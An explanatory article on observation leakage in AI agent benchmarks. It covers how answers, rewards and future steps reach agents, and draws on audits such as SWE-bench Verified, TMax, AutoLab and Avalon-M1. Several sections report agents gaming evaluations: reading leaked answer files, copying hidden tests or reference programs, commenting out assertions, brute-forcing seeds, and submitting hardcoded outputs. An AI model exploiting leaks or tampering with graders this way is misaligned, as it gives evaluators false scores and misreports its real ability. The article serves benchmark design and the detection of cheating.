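# Observation leakage in agent benchmarks: how ground-truth answers, rewards and future steps inflate scores

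## What does an agent in a benchmark see, and what should be hidden from it?

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks used to measure how well AI agents complete work. Developers quote the scores when they release new models. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It calls a tool (a database query, a web search, a shell command), reads the result and decides what to do next.

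A benchmark score means something only if the agent had to do the work. Every benchmark stores information that the agent should not see, most importantly the correct answer. Observation leakage occurs when some of this information reaches the agent, sometimes through a file, a tool result or an error message. Machine learning has an older, related term, data leakage. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) describes it as a spurious link between a model's inputs and the thing it should predict, which arises from how someone collected, sampled or prepared the data and usually makes the model look better than it is. Leaks can happen in many more ways with an agent than with a fixed table of data, because the agent can explore its environment and open files that nobody meant it to find.

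### One run at a refund desk

The following invented task copies the set-up of the retail tasks in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents.

Before the run starts, the harness (the software that sets up tasks, passes observations to the agent and calls the grader) builds a fresh copy of an online shop, with a database of orders and a few tools for reading and changing it. In a coding task, the agent would also get a sandbox, a container or virtual machine where it can run commands without affecting anything outside. The harness then gives the agent the task text, which here is the shop's refund policy and a first message from a customer played by a second language model. Her kettle leaks, and she wants a refund on order R-1182. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, or within 90 days for faulty goods if the agent has first filed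 a fault report.

The agent calls a tool, `get_order("R-1182")`, and the tool returns a record:

```
order_id:   R-1182
item:       electric kettle
price:      64.00
paid_with:  card ending 4417
delivered:  2 March
today:      20 April
```

This record is an observation, as is everything else the environment puts into the agent's context, including the policy, the customer's messages, web pages, screenshots and error messages. Forty-nine days have passed since delivery, so the ordinary window has closed and the rule on faulty goods applies. The agent asks what is wrong with the kettle, files a fault report, refunds 64.00 to the card, tells the customer and ends the conversation. In this task the final submission is the state of the shop when the agent finishes. In a coding task it would be a patch, and in a research task a written answer.

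A scaffold is the loop of prompts, tools and memory around the model that carries out the model's calls and feeds back the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness", which is easy to confuse with the evaluation harness. The transcript is the full record of messages, tool calls and observations.

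The grader, a program or another model, comes last and scores the finished run. It compares the run with the ground truth, which for this task is one fault report and one refund of 64.00 to the original card. It checks the database because an agent's closing message is weak evidence that the task was done. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight when no reservation exists.

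Yao and colleagues compute the reward as $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$, where each factor is 0 or 1. The action factor is 1 if the final database exactly matches the reference, and the output factor is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers the one that saves more. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, make no other change to the database, and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages. The task file lists the return and both figures, but the agent never sees this file and can reach the database only through the tools.

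### State, observation and history

A little notation makes the idea of a leak more exact. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, which includes the whole database, the customer's private instructions and whatever the harness stores for grading. An observation function $O$ determines what the agent gets to read:

$$o_t = O(s_t)$$

The agent acts on the history so far, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$, because it never sees the state $s_t$ directly. Its policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next action. The action moves the environment to a new state $s_{t+1}$, with some randomness if a language model plays the customer, and the loop repeats. At the end, the grader applies a scoring function $R$ to the final state and the transcript. Researchers call this a partially observable Markov decision process. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling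 Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) uses this form for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with an observation function that returns user messages and tool results but not the complete state.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) specifies what the agent can observe in its 555 customer-management tasks. The agent sees the visible dialogue, the results of its tool calls, and the instructions and tool descriptions currently available to it. It does not see the raw database, the customer's private instruction or the list of checks used to grade it, and it receives no reward before the interaction ends.

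Let $z$ be the hidden part of the state that is relevant to the score, which may include the reference answer, the grader's result so far or future events. Let $O^*$ be the observation function the designer intended and $O$ the one that actually runs. Observation leakage occurs when the agent can learn more about $z$ from its history under $O$ than it could under $O^*$.

In a solvable task, a perfect reasoner could usually deduce the right answer from the intended observations alone. The refund decision, for example, follows from the policy, the dates and the fault. A leaked answer may therefore give the agent no more than it could in principle have deduced, but it lets the agent skip the deduction that the benchmark was meant to measure.

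You can mechanically test whether a stored reference answer leaks by replacing it with a wrong one, leaving the rest of the shop unchanged, and repeating the same tool calls. If anything the agent reads changes, the answer is leaking. This test doesn't work for the customer's private instructions, because those should affect what she writes. Some hidden state should reach the agent gradually and by the intended route, so the definition compares $O$ with $O^*$ instead of requiring that $O$ reveal nothing.

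*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a check of this kind. In twelve of its tasks, the agent's first attempt at an important operation returns an inconclusive reply. At the returns desk, for example, a refund comes back as "processing", but it went through in one hidden version of the world and failed in the other. Offline tests confirm that everything the agent has read up to that point is identical in both versions, so the agent can find out what happened only by looking up the refund. If the two replies differed even by a reference number, an agent could learn to tell the versions apart without checking. Across fifteen models and all twelve tasks, agents completed 67 of 180 runs in which the operation had taken effect and 14 of 180 in which it had not.

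Storing an answer in the environment is harmless as long as no observation reveals it to the agent. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore treat information flow as a separate component of the benchmark, alongside the environment and the scoring rule. They use "exposure" for the dangerous condition in which the agent can reach score-relevant information, or control the scoring, although it was meant to rely on something else. An exposed file that the agent never uses does not invalidate its run.

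*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), a textbook, warns designers against "including information in the observation that the agent should not have access to", such as the ground-truth answer, the reward value or future task steps. Roitman claims that this leakage inflates benchmark scores and produces agents that "fail catastrophically when deployed" where the information is absent, but offers no measurements for either claim. Testing the first claim requires running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the leak, while testing the second requires studying what agents learn when they train on leaked information. Later sections examine both claims.

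### Three faulty order records

If the developer of the refund-desk tool takes a shortcut and returns the whole database row, the agent also sees fields meant only for the harness. Even one of those fields can invalidate the task.

```
expected_decision:  approve_refund_64.00
```

This line gives the agent the ground truth. The agent no longer needs to count the days since delivery or find the clause on faulty goods, so an agent that cannot do either will get the refund right as often as one that can.

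```
score_so_far:  0.5
```

Here the harness keeps a running score, with half a point for the fault report and half for the refund, and the tool passes it to the agent. The agent can try something, fetch the record again and check whether the score has gone up, so it can use trial and error instead of reading the policy. It can also see from the score when to stop. This mistake is easy to make because, in the usual programming interface for such environments, which Roitman describes, one function called `step` takes an action and returns the observation and the reward together. The reward is there for the learning algorithm to use during training. The harness has to separate the two and show the agent only the observation.

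```
next_required_step:  create_fault_report
```

This version reveals the order of work, but not the outcome or the grade. The order is where a careless agent is most likely to fail, by paying the refund before it files the report. Future events can leak too. An agent working on 20 April would learn the outcome from a note in the record dated 22 April that reads "refund completed, case closed".

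These kinds of leaked information overlap. In τ-bench, the ground truth is a list of database changes, so a leaked next step is also part of the answer. Including such a field can sometimes be reasonable. A real shop's software might well suggest a resolution to its staff, in which case reading the suggestion is part of the job. Whether to hide the field depends on which ability the task is meant to test, and evaluators disagree about some cases.

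### Memorised answers and altered graders

Training contamination and tampering with the grader can also make scores overstate ability, and people often confuse them with leakage. In the notation above, leakage is a fault in $O$. Contamination affects $\pi$, because the model was trained on the benchmark's questions or answers, and tampering affects $R$.

The best-known case of training contamination is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. In each task, an agent gets a bug report from an open-source Python project and the code as it stood before the repair. Tests hidden from the agent then check whether its fix works. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty tests.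 Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found material faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct fixes or check for things not in the bug report.

The other reason is that models have memorized some of the tasks, which come from public code that many AI developers use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, and all three could reproduce the original human fix, or details of the task's wording, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI compares this to giving students the questions and solutions before an exam.

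One task from the Django web framework shows how memorisation differs from leakage. Its tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the bug report does not explicitly ask for. While working on the problem, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model learned this in training, so it would have known it even in a perfectly sealed sandbox. A designer can fix a leak by deleting the leaked file, but needs a new task if the model has memorised the answer.

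Scores on SWE-bench Verified kept rising after OpenAI stopped using it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports a best result of 97.00% in September 2026, and the testing firm vals.ai has archived the benchmark as saturated. Yet OpenAI's audit found material faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks. A score of 97% allows only 15 failures, so the top model must have passed at least 67 of the faulty tasks. Memory of the original fixes would explain some of those passes, though stronger models may also have become better at guessing from a project's habits what its tests require. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation on July 8, 2026, because an estimated 30% or so of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Memory was not a reason for the withdrawal.

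Grader tampering is the reverse of leakage, because the agent acts on the system that scores it. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old transcripts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and sorted what they found into "solution contamination", where a model finds information that reveals the solution, and "grader gaming", where it exploits a gap in the scoring. The first label is unfortunate, since this contamination happens during the run, not during training.

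On SWE-bench Verified, some agents solved tasks by looking up newer versions of the code on GitHub or installing them with a package manager. This happened in at least 0.1% of the logs. In at least 0.2%, agents commented out the assertion checks so that the tests would pass. Agents can also game a benchmark without tampering with the grader. On a set of cybersecurity tasks, they got credit in 4.8% of logs by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

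A single run can involve both leakage and tampering. If an agent opens the grader's source code and finds the expected value, that is a leak, and if it then rewrites the file, that is tampering. At the refund desk, tampering would mean changing the stored reference answer to match what the agent had already done. In background notes to the same work, NIST, the center's parent agency, says that for measurement the evaluator's intent matters, not the model's. An agent that reads `expected_decision` only because the tool returned it, with no intent to cheat, can still get an inflated score.

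## When does seeing the answer count as a leak?

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the published code and data. It uses the same questions about 90 papers at three levels of difficulty. At the easy level, the agent gets the complete output of a successful run and has to find the answers in it. At the medium level, it gets instructions and a Dockerfile (a recipe for building the software environment) and has to run the code first. At the hard level, it gets only the instructions, so it must also install the right software and work out which command to run. The best agent completed 60% of the easy tasks and 21% of the hard ones.

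A file of results in the agent's folder is therefore an input at the easy level and a leak at the hard level, even if its contents are identical. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann et al., 2025) varies the information in a similar way for 40 known security holes in web applications. In the "one-day" setting, the agent receives the published description of the hole, like an attacker who has read the announcement. In the "zero-day" setting, it has to find the hole itself. Whether a piece of information is a leak depends on which capability the score should measure.

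### Task validity and protocol validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines task validity as the condition that a task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the target capability. Its Agentic Benchmark Checklist divides this condition into items a designer can check, including whether the agent is fully isolated from the ground truth.

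An agent should be able to pass a task if and only if it has the capability being tested. In WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, even a capable agent could not pass some tasks because of limits on how often agents could load the sites. An agent can also pass a task without the capability, and a leak is only one way to do so. In some of τ-bench's airline tasks, customers want things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. An agent that returns empty responses passes these tasks too, without looking anything up. It scored 38% on the airline tasks overall, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o.

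The checklist has a second condition, outcome validity, under which a pass from the grader should mean that the agent really completed the task. Write $C$ for "the agent has the capability", $T$ for "the agent completes the task" and $P$ for "the grader passes the run". The two conditions are then

$$C \Leftrightarrow T \ \text{(task validity)} \qquad\qquad T \Leftrightarrow P \ \text{(outcome validity)}$$

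A leak invalidates the inference from $T$ to $C$, because the agent completes the task without the capability, whereas a faulty grader invalidates the inference from $P$ to $T$. Real agents sometimes guess right, or fail at things they can usually do, so these equivalences hold only approximately in any benchmark.

Shao and colleagues use a single condition, protocol validity, for everything between the task and the score. A score supports a claim about a capability only if success in the evaluation requires that capability, or in symbols, $P \Rightarrow C$. They argue that "every available action that can improve the score belongs to the effective task", regardless of the instructions. As worded, the condition rules out only inflated scores, though Shao and colleagues also flag a task in which a faulty configuration can force a score of zero.

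### From exposure to a misleading score

Shao and colleagues break a failure of protocol validity into three steps: the benchmark exposes a shortcut, the agent exploits it, and the resulting score misleads people about the agent's capability. Evidence that one step happened is not evidence that the next one did.

In one task from AutoLab, a set of 36 long research and engineering tasks, the answer was exposed but the agent didn't use it. The agent has to write a fast program for joining two tables. The set-up computes the expected number of matches and a checksum, and leaves both in a folder that the agent can read. A program that returned those two values would finish almost instantly. The agent never opened the folder and wrote a program that actually performed the join, so its score is sound. The task still needs to be fixed because another agent might read the folder and copy the values.

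An agent can also use an exposure without inflating its score, for instance by copying leaked labels into a submission that earns no credit. A score can be misleading even when the agent exploited nothing. In the WildClawBench benchmark, an agent read a book chapter it had to summarise and stopped without writing anything. The grader gave the empty submission full marks, even though the benchmark's validity check had marked it invalid.

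Published counts do not always separate exposures from misleading scores. Shao and colleagues report "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks (24 of 36). According to their appendix, all 24 tasks contain an exposure, but in several of them the agent did the work honestly. The figure therefore measures how many tasks had a shortcut available, and the share of misleading scores must be lower.

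Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, grade access to the ground truth from 0 to 3. A 3 means that the agent demonstrably got the answer and passed because of it. A 2 means that the agent "can or does" reach forbidden content that is not enough for a pass, so this grade covers both exposure and use. The AI scanners that apply the scale must also treat an answer in the task text as a possible violation, even if the model ignores it. That is sensible for finding tasks to repair, but the flagged runs may include some whose scores were not inflated.

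### Sources of exposure and levels of engagement

Shao and colleagues sort exposures by the part of the benchmark they come from, but don't separate observation leaks from other faults. The last column of this table separates them, using the definition of a leak as a fault in the observation function $O$.

| Source of exposure | What becomes available | Example | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
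| Answer source | A public or famous solution | The original repair is in the project's public repository | Observation leak if the agent finds the solution during the run, training contamination if it remembers it |
| Hidden state | Withheld files, labels or settings | Test labels are stored where the agent works | Observation leak |
| Generation mechanism | A pattern in how the benchmark produces its data | Variables always appear in causal order | Observation leak, by inference |
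| Interaction feedback | Hidden values that the agent can infer from the grader's replies | Repeated scores let the agent home in on a target | Observation leak |
| Evaluation pipeline | A gap in the timing or scoring | A speed test repeats its warm-up inputs, so a program can store the results | Grader fault |

"Hidden state" has a narrower meaning here than in the general definition of leakage, which uses the term for everything the task is meant to keep from the agent.

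The generation mechanism is the least obvious source of leakage, because the agent may never see a forbidden file. In one test that Shao and colleagues constructed, the agent gets measurements of several variables and has to work out which cause which. The program that generated the data always put a variable's column after the columns of its causes. An agent that noticed this could ignore every later column when looking for a variable's causes, which removes the hardest part of the problem. Shuffling the columns would have prevented this.

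Shao and colleagues also record what the agent did with the exposure, on four levels:

- *None*: the agent did not use the exposure, or the grader produced the unsupported score by itself.
- *Passive*: the information arrived without the agent looking for it and influenced the result. The refund-desk agent that receives `expected_decision` from an ordinary tool call belongs here.
- *Active*: the agent deliberately read, searched for or adapted to the exposed information.
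- *Engineered*: the agent built something to exploit the exposure. In another constructed test, an agent had to learn by trial which of several options paid best. It tried about 200,000 random seeds until one reproduced the first observation exactly, and from then on it could calculate the best option in every round.

The levels describe behaviour and not damage: an agent that deliberately reads an exposed but irrelevant file counts as active, and its result stands.

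### Four hard cases

In one CORE-Bench task, the agent is told to run three scripts, the last of which draws a plot, and report the labels of the orange and blue lines. GPT-5.4 opened the plotting script, found both labels in the code and passed without running any of the scripts. Human reviewers working with Mohl and colleagues gave this a 3.

The agent needs the script to do the job, so the script was never secret. Nothing leaked if the intended observations $O^*$ are a list of permitted files, but the labels leaked if $O^*$ is the set of facts that the agent may learn before it has done the work. The second reading fits the benchmark better, because Siegel and colleagues wrote the questions to check whether the agent had executed the code correctly. They included at least one question per task that an agent could not guess, but that doesn't stop an agent from reading the label. Mohl and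 colleagues found similar shortcuts at the easy level. The fault is smaller there, because the agent doesn't have to run the code and skips only reading the figure.

Some bug reports in SWE-bench Verified describe the eventual fix word for word, including which files to change. Mohl and colleagues list these reports under access to the ground truth and note that they make the tasks trivial, but call them "arguably allowable". The reports are not a leak, because the designers give them to the agent on purpose, and a programmer working from the same real report would have had the same help. Passing such a task shows that the agent can implement a fix someone else has described, but gives little evidence of whether it can diagnose a bug.

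The third case comes from CVE-Bench. To break into a program called dtale, Claude Opus 4.6 needed the secret key that protects the program's login sessions. It produced the key without having read it anywhere in the run, forged a session cookie and passed. This cannot be an observation leak, because no observation contained the key. It is harder to say whether it is training contamination, and the human reviewer and both AI scanners gave it only a 1, for a potential violation.

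The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own version of CVE-Bench. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* allows agents to download and inspect the target's source code, as human security researchers often do, but not to look up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. An agent that found the key in dtale's source would have followed that rule. Remembering the source seems equally harmless, but remembering a published exploit would defeat the purpose of the task. The transcript does not show which of the two the model remembered.

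The last case involves a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any input of a given size in order by swapping pairs of values. In an AutoLab task, the agent must search for a network that sorts 16 inputs with as few comparisons as possible. The task's metadata identifies a network with 60 comparisons, which Shao and colleagues call optimal, and its construction is public. The agent submitted this network with no trace of a search and received full reward. Shao and colleagues classify the answer source as exposed, its use as active and the score as misleading.

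Shao and colleagues are right about the score if it is meant to measure skill at searching for networks. It is less clear where the agent got its answer. The task leaked if the agent read the whole construction during the run, but if it read only the number 60 and remembered the construction, this is training contamination, as with the key to dtale. In a separate check on science questions, their audit excluded answers that a model had memorised and produced without tools. They don't explain whether the sorting network differs from those answers.

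### Is retrieval a real skill?

A programmer who needed that sorting network would look it up, and nobody would call it cheating. Engineers routinely search the web, read a project's history and reuse existing solutions. One can object that a benchmark that forbids this measures an artificial skill, and that an agent that finds a published answer has done what an employer would want.

Evaluators let agents look up a good deal of information. *CTFusion* (2026) studies capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants break into practice systems to find a secret string. Web search is a basic part of solving them, so its test agent starts every challenge with a search. This counts as cheating only if the agent relies on an earlier write-up of the challenge. CAISI also saw agents use the internet legitimately to install software, consult documentation and look up the factors of large numbers.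 It warns that overly strict rules can also distort a measurement, because they stop a model from doing things it could do in real use.

The objection is weakest for benchmarks built from bugs that programmers have already fixed. CAISI points out that an engineer repairing a real bug cannot copy a fix that someone else will write later. Skill at finding such fixes doesn't help an agent with a bug that is still open. CAISI therefore counts information as solution contamination only if the evaluator did not intend the agent to have it and the realistic setting would not provide it.

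The sorting network does not meet the second part of that definition, because the published answer is available in real life too. The score may be a fair measure of how well an agent retrieves known constructions, but developers cannot report it as evidence that the agent can discover new ones. This matters when predicting how the agent will do on a problem with no published answer.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* makes the same argument for coding benchmarks. He writes that some evaluations should leave the web and the project history open because they test how well agents use the context of a real codebase. He sees a problem when "access changes what the score means". Jain's company, Cursor, makes a coding tool and has its own benchmark built from private code, which gives it a reason to criticise public ones. But it also applies the argument to its own model,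 Composer 2.5. It does not treat the model's standard SWE-bench Pro score as reliable, because that score mixes coding ability with access to known fixes.

Open access also affects comparisons between models. NIST's *Background* observes that loopholes penalise models that follow the intent of their instructions more closely. If agents are allowed to look up the fix, they should all know that, but often the rule is missing. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access and discovered from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran it without. It had found no clear preferred configuration in the benchmark's documentation.

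## How do ground-truth answers get into files, tool results and simulated replies?

Many leaks happen entirely inside the environment and, unlike looking up a published fix, don't require web access. The harness has to store the ground truth somewhere, and task designers often put it close to the agent because the set-up script, tools and grader share one container or program. The answer can reach the agent through a file, a tool result, an error message, a prompt, the arrangement of the data or a simulated user's replies.

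### Answer files in the sandbox

In the simplest case, the set-up script saves the reference answer in a file for the grader, and the agent works in the same file system with permission to read it.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang et al., 2026) describes a task like this from TMax, a public collection of about 14,400 synthetic environments for training command-line agents. The agent gets a video of a news broadcast and must recover the text scrolling along the bottom. It is supposed to extract one frame per second, crop each frame, run text-recognition software, repair garbled characters and put the fragments in order. The grader compares the result with `/app/ground_truth.txt` and requires a similarity of at least 0.85.

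The agent found this file next to the video and read it. It still tried to do the task properly, but its reconstruction was full of repeated and corrupted fragments, and the agent measured its similarity to the leaked file at only 0.368. It then submitted the leaked text and received full reward, although its own attempt would have failed. Without the leaked answer, the agent might have kept improving its reconstruction, so 0.368 is not necessarily the best it could do.

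The leaked file can also be a program. In another TMax task, a voice memo describes a 3 × 3 matrix, and the agent has to write a script that multiplies any vector by it. The grader runs the script on random vectors and compares its output with that of a reference program, `oracle_transform.py`, which is stored in the agent's container. The agent printed the program, copied its three constants and remarked that it had not needed the audio. Making the source code unreadable would not have fixed this task if the agent could still run the program, because calling it on (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) returns the three columns of the matrix.

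Test data can contain the answer even if nobody saved it as an answer. One security task requires the agent to decrypt a vault and reverse-engineer a malicious program to learn a 12-byte signature, then write a scanner that finds the signature in logs. The sample log in the container has the full signature on 42 lines, and the instructions give the first four bytes. An agent could search the log for those four bytes and find the rest of the signature without decrypting the vault or analyzing the program.

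Shao and colleagues found a more complete leak in SWE-bench Pro, in a task about SSH connections in Ansible, a program for managing remote computers. A temporary folder in the container held a readable copy of the repository, with both the repaired code and the hidden tests. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, extracted the test file and ran it. It then compared each source file changed by the repair with the repaired version and confirmed that they matched byte for byte. It submitted the original human fix as its patch. Either leak alone would have invalidated the task, because the repaired code gives the agent the answer and the hidden tests let it grade its attempts before submitting one.

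Shao and colleagues attribute 8 of the 24 exposures they found in AutoLab to files or settings that the agent should not have been able to read. In one case, the held-out labels were in the agent's container image. Mohl and colleagues mention a similar finding about SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where faults in the file system could have let agents reach the ground truth.

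### Tool results and error messages

An agent can also receive the answer through a tool result, without opening a file. A tool is a function in the harness that usually returns a structured object with several fields, which the harness converts to text for the language model. If the harness converts the whole object instead of only the field meant for the agent, the other fields also enter the agent's context, including any that contain the answer.

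In this invented example, the refund-desk agent has refunded the wrong amount:

```
result = ToolResult(
    text     = "Refund of 46.00 issued.",
    reward   = 0.0,
    metadata = {"order": "R-1182", "expected_refund": 64.00})

observation = result.text     # intended
observation = str(result)     # also shows reward and metadata
```

The last two lines are alternatives. Both run without an error, and a developer testing the tool by hand may prefer the second because its extra fields help with debugging.

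Exception messages leak answers in a similar way. When a tool call fails, the harness often passes the exception message to the agent so that it can correct the mistake and try again. A message such as "unknown order number" is helpful, but if the failure comes from code that compares the agent's input with the reference answer, the message may be "expected 64.00, got 46.00". Testing libraries commonly print both values because human programmers need them. An agent that receives such a message learns the right answer after one wrong attempt.

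### An audit of 147 training environments

The largest audit of such leaks comes from the company General Reasoning. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter language model to work as a team of up to nine agents, using 147 environments with about 2.2 million tasks. Every one to three days throughout training, the researchers examined transcripts from 10,000 to 100,000 sessions, looking among other things for text in the feedback that resembled a reference answer. They confirmed each finding in the raw logs.

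They found that 60 of the environments, or about 41%, returned some form of the reference to the model, usually through feedback text, tool results converted to text with their metadata, or exception messages shown to the agent so it could retry. A separate category, which may overlap with the first, covers 14 environments. In most of these, an agent could recover the solution from places such as mounted files, repository history or the internet.

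Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. The fixes also dealt with crashes, broken tasks and faulty grading, so the total is not a count of leaks. In 49 repositories, for example, they repaired faults that had ended sessions early.

The figure of 60 counts environments that exposed "some form of the reference." That includes complete answers, but also grading rubrics and the names of hidden tests, which help an agent much less. The count also doesn't show whether these leaks inflated scores. The true number of environments with leaks could be higher, because an environment was counted only if the team noticed the leak and fixed it.

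These were training environments, which use the reward to train the model rather than to measure it. The company built most of them and took others from public releases, including TMax and SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks from real software projects. Zarov and colleagues had trouble with nearly all the open environments they adopted. Benchmarks use the same parts (a sandbox, tools and a grader) and can have the same faults, but the audit does not show how many published benchmarks do.

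Many of the faults were first noticed in transcripts rather than in code review. In leaks like the one in the refund example, the faulty line looks ordinary, and the problem becomes obvious only when someone reads what the agent received.

### Test data in prompts and worked examples

Developers often put a few solved examples in an agent's prompt to show it what a good run looks like (few-shot prompting). The examples have to match the benchmark's format, and the easiest place to find them is the benchmark itself. If a developer copies them from the test tasks, the agent starts every run with solutions to some of those tasks in its context.

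The official τ-bench repository included a few-shot agent whose examples contained actual benchmark tasks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) discovered the leak while comparing nine models on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a project of 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They had already finished testing the agent when they found the leak by searching the logs with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find patterns in transcripts. They discarded all of that agent's results.

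This leak was in the scaffold rather than the environment, so it affected only agents that used those prompts. That makes it especially harmful to comparisons, because a weaker model in the few-shot agent could outscore a stronger model in another scaffold, and readers might credit the difference to the model or to the technique of giving examples.

The task text can leak answers in the same way. One TMax task asks for a C++ program that inspects three binary files and reports two properties of each. The instructions include three lines of sample output to show the format, but these happen to be the correct answers for the three files. The agent could not get its program to work reliably. It then copied the sample lines into the results file, described this as "a hardcoded output file", and received full reward. A sample with invented file names would have shown the format just as well.

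### Data whose order gives away the answer

The arrangement of values in the data can reveal the answer even when no single value is secret. Shao and colleagues constructed a causal-discovery test in which each variable's column came after the columns of its causes. An agent that used the column order raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639.

The order helps so much because data collected by observation alone often do not show which way a cause runs. If two variables $A$ and $B$ rise and fall together, their joint distribution can be written in two ways:

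$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b \mid a) = p(b)\,p(a \mid b)$$

The first form fits the case where $A$ causes $B$, and the second fits the case where $B$ causes $A$. Choosing between them requires either further evidence, such as patterns involving other variables, or assumptions about the noise. An agent that knows the columns are in causal order only has to regress each column on those to its left and keep the ones that have an effect. Four variables allow 543 causal graphs, but only 64 of them are consistent with a given order.

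This leak is easy to create by accident. A program that simulates causal data must calculate each cause before its effects, and it is simplest to save the columns in that order. The leak is also hard to notice. Methods for causal discovery often make assumptions about structure, so code that considers only earlier columns as possible causes looks like a reasonable modelling choice. A reviewer would have to know how the generator ordered the columns to see the problem.

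This constructed case, based on a task from the machine-learning benchmark MLS-Bench, shows how large the effect can be but not how often it occurs. Shao and colleagues audited 139 ordinary runs on a version of that benchmark and found no misleading scores.

Settings that come with the data can also reveal part of the answer, such as a configuration file that lists the true number of groups in a dataset when the agent is supposed to work that number out.

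### Simulated users who know the answer

A language model that plays the customer needs some private information, such as what the customer bought. Designers may also give it the reference solution to keep its replies consistent with the grading criteria. The model can then leak the solution to the agent, and often the only safeguard is an instruction not to reveal it.

A simulated customer who has seen the reference solution could reveal it to the agent. At the refund desk, for example, the agent might ask the customer how to proceed, and she could reply, "Please file a fault report and then refund 64.00 to my card." A real customer would not know the shop's internal procedure. A tool could leak the answer in the same way if a language model that knows the answer generates its output.

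*Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (Ghoroghchian, Scoccola et al., 2026) calls this "oracle leakage", meaning that the simulated user, or "oracle", reveals information that a real user would not. Its tasks involve ambiguous database requests. For example, "List the top earners" does not specify how many people to list or what counts as earnings. The agent asks questions to clarify the request, then writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases.

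The simulated user has two parts that can leak: a matcher, which identifies the ambiguities a question addresses, and a responder, which writes the reply. If the agent asks how many people to list and the matcher also marks the meaning of "earnings" as addressed, the agent gets an answer it did not ask for. The responder leaks if it adds details to a justified answer, such as the names of the database columns to use.

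Let $U = (m, r)$ be the simulated user with matcher $m$ and responder $r$, and let $U^* = (m^*, r^*)$ be a perfect one that reveals exactly what a real user would. If $J(\pi; U)$ is the success rate of an agent that asks questions according to policy $\pi$, the leakage is

$$\text{Leak}_J = J(\pi;\, m, r) - J(\pi;\, m^*, r^*)$$

The result can be negative if the simulator is less helpful than a real person. Measuring it directly would require people to answer the agent's questions in every run, which is expensive. Ghoroghchian and colleagues therefore replace only the responder and keep the matcher:

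$$\Delta J_{\text{resp}} = J(\pi;\, m, r) - J(\pi;\, m, r^*)$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves $J(\pi; m, r^*) - J(\pi; m^*, r^*)$, which depends only on how the real matcher differs from a perfect one. The size of this error is provably at most the total variation distance (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the runs the two matchers produce. The shortcut is therefore accurate when the matcher rarely makes mistakes that change the conversation. It also doesn't need another language model to judge whether a reply revealed too much.

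The matcher is tested by showing the agent the wrong request. The agent's questions are then about a different task, so a good matcher should give them little credit. Some credit may still be fair, because a general question can apply to many requests.

### What the measurements show

Ghoroghchian and colleagues assembled 8,380 tasks from six datasets. A small model, Qwen3-8B, asked the questions, and a larger coding model wrote the SQL. Much of the benefit of asking is legitimate. With a rule-based simulated user, success on one dataset was 26.3% without questions, 66.7% with the agent's own questions and 86.2% when every ambiguity was resolved. Any leakage would add to these gains, so a high score after a conversation is not evidence of a leak.

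They then compared responders that could and could not read the reference SQL, using the same matcher. For an agent that raises every ambiguity, access to the SQL increased leakage on three of the five datasets, by up to 10.4 percentage points. For the agent's own questions, the increase was up to 7.1 points. One dataset showed no detectable change. Giving the responder the answer therefore creates leakage, but the amount depends heavily on the task.

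A simulator can leak even without access to the reference query. When Gemma-3-27B simulated the user instead of Qwen3-14B, the agent's success rate was higher on all six datasets, rising from 57.7% to 69.3% on one of them. In the wrong-request test on that dataset, the agent's questions received credit for 9.9% of the ambiguities with Qwen and 70.9% with Gemma. Gemma was evidently giving credit for questions that had little to do with the task.

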